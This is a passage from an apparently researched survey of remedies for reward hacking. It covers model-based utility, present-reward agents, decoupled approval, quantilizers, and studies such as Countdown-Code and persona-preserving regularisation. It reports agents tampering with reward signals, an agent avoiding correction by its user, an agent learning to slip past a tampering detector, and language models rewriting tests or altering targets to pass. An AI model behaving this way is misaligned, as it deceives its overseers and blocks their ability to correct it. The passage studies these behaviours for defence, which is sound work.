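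| Compared with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Compared with aspiration level | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Compared with both | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparing r with a fixed aspiration level subtracts the same constant from r at every step. Since every life had the same length, this couldn't change which policy was best, but it did change how the agents learned. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each visit to an empty square gives −0.95 and lowers the agent's estimate for that square. Unvisited squares still have an estimate of 0, so the agent prefers them. An agent with only the task reward values all empty squares equally until it finds the food.

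Lower rewards also made it easier for the agents to leave a square once its food had moved. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives 1 at every step on the food square eventually values that square at 100, while an agent that receives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 values it at 5. When the food moves, the first agent takes a long time to unlearn its high estimate. The second receives −0.95 per step and soon leaves.

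Dubey and colleagues treat the internal reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, though they acknowledge that this is simplistic. By this measure, the agents that did best at the task were moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be happy doing nothing on any empty square, because it would receive a reward of 0.1 there, and it would probably never find the food.

Setting the aspiration level too high also causes harm. In a larger grid, where food was harder to reach and finding it sent the agent back to a starting area, some agents came to avoid food because they had visited the starting squares so often and been dissatisfied each time. One took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding the comparison with expectation corrected this, because an agent that expects little from a square isn't disappointed when it gets nothing. Lowering the aspiration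 level by 10 per cent halfway through life also helped. Dubey and colleagues also report that when options are nearly equal, comparison leaves the agents constantly dissatisfied and no more successful.

These gains depend on the right aspiration level for each environment, which the experimenters found by trying many values. The agents with only the task reward were also easy to beat in the grids, because they explored at random.

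Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, extended this internal reward with a signal they call pain, though they stress that it doesn't represent clinical pain. The agent treats a negative value of f as evidence of pain, updates its estimated probability of being in pain, and subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward.

They compared two versions. In the "normal" one, a single negative value raises the probability of pain from about 22 to 70 per cent, and positive values lower it again. In the "chronic" one, negative values are equally likely with and without pain, so they provide no evidence of it. By Petrowski and Gašić's numbers, the probability stays near 78 per cent whatever happens. The agent therefore loses a nearly constant amount at every step, much as it would with a fixed aspiration level.

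In a grid with moving food, agents with only the task reward averaged 1,587 points. Adding normal pain raised the average to 3,102, and adding chronic pain raised it to 4,143. When agents already had an aspiration level and the food did not move, pain made almost no difference, which fits the idea that pain and an aspiration level serve the same function.

In one comparison, the best agent with chronic pain collected more food than the best agent with normal pain, but its total well-being, the sum of its internal rewards, was negative throughout its life. Reaching the food raised its momentary well-being only to about zero. The worst performers in the same group also had chronic pain, but with other settings.

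## Changing what the agent maximises, or how hard

An agent with a capped or adapting reward still tries to maximise a number that some mechanism sends it. A designer can instead change what the agent maximises, who supplies the feedback, how hard the agent searches for the best option, or what training reinforces.

### Scoring the world instead of the picture

A robot that earns a point for every clean-looking picture can score well by sticking a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent builds a model of the world from its past observations and actions, then calculates its score from the state of the things in that model. The robot remembers putting up the photograph, so its model still contains a dirty floor and its score stays low. Hibbard compares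 this with his belief that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, where he can't see or hear them. Watching a film doesn't change that belief, even though it changes what he observes.

His first example is a world of three on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a break at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it leaves its observations alone, it can work out the hidden variable from what it saw one step earlier. If it overwrites them, the chance that the pattern has broken unseen grows with each step and the accuracy of its guesses falls towards 50 per cent, so it leaves them alone.

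This incentive depends on the world being unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it, so the agent would lose nothing by deluding itself. The designer also has to specify what to score before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, such as a person's name, address and photograph, to match to something in the model. The match may fail, or several things may fit the description.

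Everitt and colleagues point to a harder problem. The scoring program must read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might record 90 per cent confidence that the floor is dirty as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old program would then read the belief as 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean. Even if the model never changes, the agent might find beliefs that the program misreads, which would be another form of reward hacking.

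### Judging the future by today's scoring

Hibbard's design deals with false input. An agent that can rewrite the scoring program needs a different remedy, and Everitt and colleagues analyse one that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on machines able to change their own code. An ordinary reward agent expects each future state to earn whatever the scoring program in force at that time will give it. Under *present-reward optimisation*, the agent scores every future state with the program it has now. If Θ(t) is the program at step t and m is the last step, the agent at step k replaces

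R(s(k+1), Θ(k+1)) + ... + R(s(m), Θ(m))

with

R(s(k+1), Θ(k)) + ... + R(s(m), Θ(k))

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the difference. At first, a rock is wrongly worth +1 and a diamond −1. The agent can either visit the user, who corrects both values, or flip the diamond's value without the user. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and whatever the agent delivers stays in the goal area for five steps.

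| Course of action | Ordinary reward agent's total | Present-reward agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, deliver the rock | 5 | 5 |
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | 5 | −5 |
| Flip the diamond's value, deliver both | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary agent tampers, but the present-reward agent doesn't, because by its present scoring a diamond in the goal area is worth −1 even after the flip. The same reasoning also leads it to resist correction, so it avoids the user and delivers the rock, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted.

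Everitt and colleagues show that this side effect depends on how the agent predicts its own later choices. The agent in the table is sophisticated, so it knows that visiting the user would make it deliver diamonds. A naive agent assumes that it will keep delivering the rock whatever happens to the scoring. It expects 5 points whether or not it visits the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the values. In the original grid, it passes the user on its way, its scoring is corrected, and it then delivers the diamond.

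So naivety, which made the postponing agent fail, makes this agent easier to correct. But the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. It also won't protect its scoring from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to guard the scoring against accidents or to let people change it.

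Both versions assume that the scoring program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Neither version improves a bad scoring rule. For example, a robot that parks in front of a clean tile is already maximising its present reward, so it would stay there.

### Treating reward as evidence

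An agent could instead treat its reward as evidence about a goal it doesn't yet know. Everitt and Hutter (2016) call this *value reinforcement learning* in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The agent holds several candidate utility functions, each of which scores states of the world, and uses its rewards to judge which is correct.

On its own, this doesn't stop tampering, because the agent can manufacture the evidence. In one of their examples, a chess program can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it considers two utility functions:

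| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

The program does best by losing and fixing its reward sensor at +1, because this lets it choose evidence that makes its goal easy. A reward of +1 in a lost position would prove that losing is good, so the program expects a utility of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

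Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. B is the probability that the agent will actually receive r in that state, with any tampering taken into account. C is the probability that it would give to r if the reward reported the state's true utility. In the lost position, C gives +1 a probability of 1/3. With the sensor fixed, B gives it a probability of 1, so the rule forbids the action. Losing honestly is allowed but has an expected utility of (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, and the program settles for the neutral position.

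Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule, the value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting states according to the agent's current beliefs. The reward signal does not appear in this calculation, so the agent has nothing to gain by altering it. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. They compare this with checking a fridge for milk, where deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing milk should.

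The designer needs B and C to agree in every state where nobody has tampered. Without this *consistency assumption*, the rule could forbid honest actions. The designer doesn't have to list the possible forms of tampering, or find where a neural network represents its own sensors. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out the probabilities of the utility functions from a few states that the designer knows to be honest. In a simulation with 20 states, seven levels of reward and ten candidate functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward agent always picked the delusion that gave the maximum reward of 3. In most settings, the restricted agent had only honest states to choose from.

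Some tampering still passes the test. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, since both functions predict 0 there, though the agent gains nothing by it. A candidate utility function might also value a tampered state for its own sake, which the rule doesn't address. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences open. For a robot in a real flat, the consistency assumption would probably be the main obstacle, because the robot's candidate functions would have to include something close to what the household wants.

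### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

The designer can leave the goal alone and change how feedback reaches the agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from single-step approval of the kind that MONA uses, but separate the action that the supervisor judges from the action that the agent takes. At each step:

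1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and asks the supervisor about that one.
3. The training program makes the action in the question more or less likely, according to the approval that comes back.

Suppose the robot works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever number the robot receives. With ordinary training, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With *decoupled approval*, feedback on work is 1 or 11 with equal probability, averaging 6, and feedback on tampering is 0 or 10, averaging 5. Work leads by 1 point, as it would without tampering.

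The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for this to work, but the corruption has to add the same amount whatever the question is. Suppose tampering changes the supervisor's mind about tampering, so that a question about it gets feedback of 10 while a question about work still gets 1. The average is then 5 for tampering and 1 for work, so training reinforces tampering. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break their assumption. An assistant that gradually persuaded its user to like manipulation would probably break it too.

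They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The table gives results for one of the tasks, with the approval agents trained by policy gradients.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
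| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose reward is out of reach has no reason to move the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate was presumably accidental. Agents trained with decoupled approval had the same rate. Most of the improvement came from single-step approval, which cut tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. Agents trained on approval of their own actions still threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to an apple, and decoupling removed most of this tampering. In versions trained with Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

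The experiment favoured the method by taking approval from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. A human supervisor would make more mistakes.

The detector's failure matters for any remedy that punishes tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples, and when they tested it on a new agent, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained an agent against the detector, and that agent learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without setting the detector off.

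### Stopping short of the maximum

If the feedback has a flaw, the plan with the highest return often exploits it. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* therefore takes a base distribution of plans, such as those that people would follow, ranks the plans by expected return, and draws one at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the best.

Imagine 1,000 equally likely plans for a morning's cleaning. One tampers with the scoring program, has the highest return and does 500 points' worth of damage, while the others do none. Someone who picks a plan at random causes an average of 0.5 points of damage. A maximiser always picks the tampering plan and causes 500. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws at random from the best 100 plans, so it picks the tampering plan on average once in 100 mornings and causes an average of 5 points of damage.

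That figure is the worst possible for q = 0.1. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any kind of damage that is never negative,

expected damage ≤ (expected damage under the base distribution) / q

The designer doesn't need to know what the damage is, only that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause it. A smaller q gives better plans but a weaker guarantee against damage, and at q = 0.001 the quantilizer behaves much like a maximiser.

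The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Over 100 independent mornings, the quantilizer has a 63 per cent chance of tampering at least once, compared with about 10 per cent for someone picking plans at random. If it draws each action separately instead of a plan for the whole window, the factor of 10 applies at every step, and after ten steps a harmful sequence could be ten billion times as likely as under random picking. A base distribution learned from data may also give strange plans more weight than people would.

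A more common method subtracts a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. The penalty is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best policy under it gives each plan a probability proportional to

(probability under the trusted policy) × e^(return / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, if the honest plans return 10 and tampering returns 20, the tampering plan's probability rises from 0.1 to only 0.7 per cent. If tampering returns 100, its probability is over 99.9 per cent. The quantilizer would still choose it 1 per cent of the time, because it uses only the order of the plans. Tampering pays more over a longer window, so a penalty that was strong enough for one window may be too weak for another.

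Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent limits optimisation in another way. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the world, judges each action by the worst outcome any of them predicts, and defers to a human mentor when even its best option looks too risky. In the example of the box that displays how good the world is and the camera that reads it, one hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and another is that it is the number the camera sees. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.7 under both hypotheses, while holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera gives 1 under the camera hypothesis and 0 under the box hypothesis. An ordinary agent that is 80 per cent sure of the camera hypothesis expects 0.8 from the card, so it holds the card up. The pessimistic agent keeps working because it scores the card by its worst case, which is 0.

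This restraint lasts only while the box hypothesis stays in the agent's set. If someone else's card once blocked the camera by accident, the agent would see its reward follow the card and would drop the box hypothesis. But with a wider set of hypotheses, almost any action is disastrous under at least one, so the agent may do little except call its mentor.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that advanced agents intervene in their reward doesn't apply to the pessimist, because they assume a rational planner and the pessimist isn't one. Cohen expects developers to build rational planners by default, though. The three also assume that a more advanced agent beats a weaker one whenever it can. If that's right, a cautious agent in one laboratory would be little protection against an incautious and more capable one in another.

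### Language models that can edit their own tests

Developers of language models mostly change the training instead. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on a task where they could check every answer exactly. The model receives a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 57. It gets a file for its answer and another containing the test, and returns both. In training, its reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which it never receives, is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A response that passes the test without solving the problem is a hack.

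When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to hack. They then added a common preliminary stage, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks, which o4-mini had written unprompted. After imitating the 15,599 solutions and then training on reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked 96 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked.

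The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reward alone, changed the target instead. In one case it replaced 57 with 175, a total it had managed to reach.

Khalifa and colleagues checked that the proportion of hacks mattered, and not just the amount of data, by varying the proportion while keeping the imitation set at 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19 per cent when hacks made up 5 per cent of the set, and reached roughly half when they made up 10 or 20 per cent. Hacking also spread to ordinary programming tasks. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed one benchmark's visible tests, an AI judge counted 38 per cent as hacks, up from 3 per cent.

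They tried their remedies on this model:

- *Filtering.* They removed the hacks from the imitation data. The model then hardly hacked at all during reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition.
- *Penalties.* They subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. Hacking fell below 20 per cent, and the true reward recovered and kept rising.
- *Warnings.* They added an instruction not to touch the test. Hacking fell faster than with penalties, but the true reward settled near 0.4 with a mild warning and collapsed to 0 with a strict one.
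- *Inoculation prompting.* They told the model about the loophole during training and removed this text afterwards. The model hacked nearly every problem while the text was there and almost none without it. Its true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

Inoculation prompting relies on the model learning to hack only when the prompt invites it, rather than in general. The results fit this explanation. However, the model did worse at the arithmetic than it did with filtering or penalties, possibly because it spent its training practising the hack.

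The penalties worked even though a hack still earned something. A hack under penalty p earns 1 − p and a failed attempt earns 0, so honest work earns more on average only on problems that the model solves more than 1 − p of the time. The threshold is 75 per cent for the smallest penalty and 25 per cent for the largest, which would explain why larger penalties worked better. It also fits the experiments on models that rewrote their tests in three phases, where hacking returned when honest work earned too little.

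The remedies differ in how much the developer has to know about the truth:

| Remedy | What the developer needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the imitation data | An exact check of each solution | Once, before training |
| Penalty | A detector for edits to the files | At every attempt |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the loophole | When writing the prompt |
| Rewarding correct answers directly | An exact check of each solution | At every attempt |

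Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where a developer has the resources to run the check, and a penalty otherwise. They don't list the requirements for inoculation prompting, so its entry is based on the wording of their prompt.

Both recommendations have a weakness. Filtering returned the model to a state in which it hadn't learned to hack, so it might not help the two models that discovered hacking through reward alone. The penalty used a perfect detector, because every hack in this task changes a file in a way that a simple comparison reveals. Where detection is less certain, an agent might learn to evade it, as Uesato and colleagues' agent did by moving the blocks too gradually for its detector to notice.

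### Holding on to the original model

A more recent method needs neither a detector nor an exact check. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked why a habit learned under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) sometimes spreads to others. They suggest that the persona a model shows without a system prompt is its default, and that this default influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default should then change the model's behaviour under other prompts too. Across 120 trained models, habits did stay more confined when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

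*Persona-preserving regularisation* follows from this. The model trains on reward under one system prompt, and a KL penalty discourages it from changing how it responds with no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B with programming problems whose grader accepted any model-written test function that ran without an error.

| Training | Correct, training prompt | Hacks, training prompt | Correct, no prompt | Hacks, no prompt |
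|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reward | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| Usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

The usual KL penalty, which applies under the training prompt, also eliminated hacking, but the model learned little. The persona-preserving penalty kept most of the gain in correct answers. But accuracy varies by up to six percentage points between runs, so the evidence that this penalty stops hacking is much stronger than the evidence that it does so without any loss of skill.

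It isn't clear why the penalty should stop hacking under the training prompt, where it doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it makes the model less likely to try the exploit, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer hacks to reward. If so, the method depends on the original model rarely hacking, much as a quantilizer depends on its base distribution, and it would work poorly if the original model had already imitated o4-mini's hacks. They tested this use of the method on one small model and one loophole.

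Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in Countdown-Code, where it nearly eliminated hacking. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it's unclear which of these explains the gap. Developers therefore can't rely on the technique without testing it on the model they intend to use it on.

Developers can also leave the trained model as it is and intervene while it runs. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared the internal activations of Qwen3.5-27B when it was reasoning its way into a hack and when it was declining one, and obtained a direction v that separates the two. At each step of the model's reasoning, they measure how far the activations h extend along v and cut off anything beyond a threshold τ:

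h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

Activations below the threshold stay unchanged, which is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Wu and Tang used a similar direction to penalise hacking during training. Meek and colleagues do not train with theirs, because a model trained against a monitor of its activations can learn to evade it. They report a significant reduction in hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and directions found in programming tasks also reduced hacking in other kinds of task. The labels used to find the direction came from an AI judge that did not always agree with human annotators, and all the programming transcripts came from a single model.
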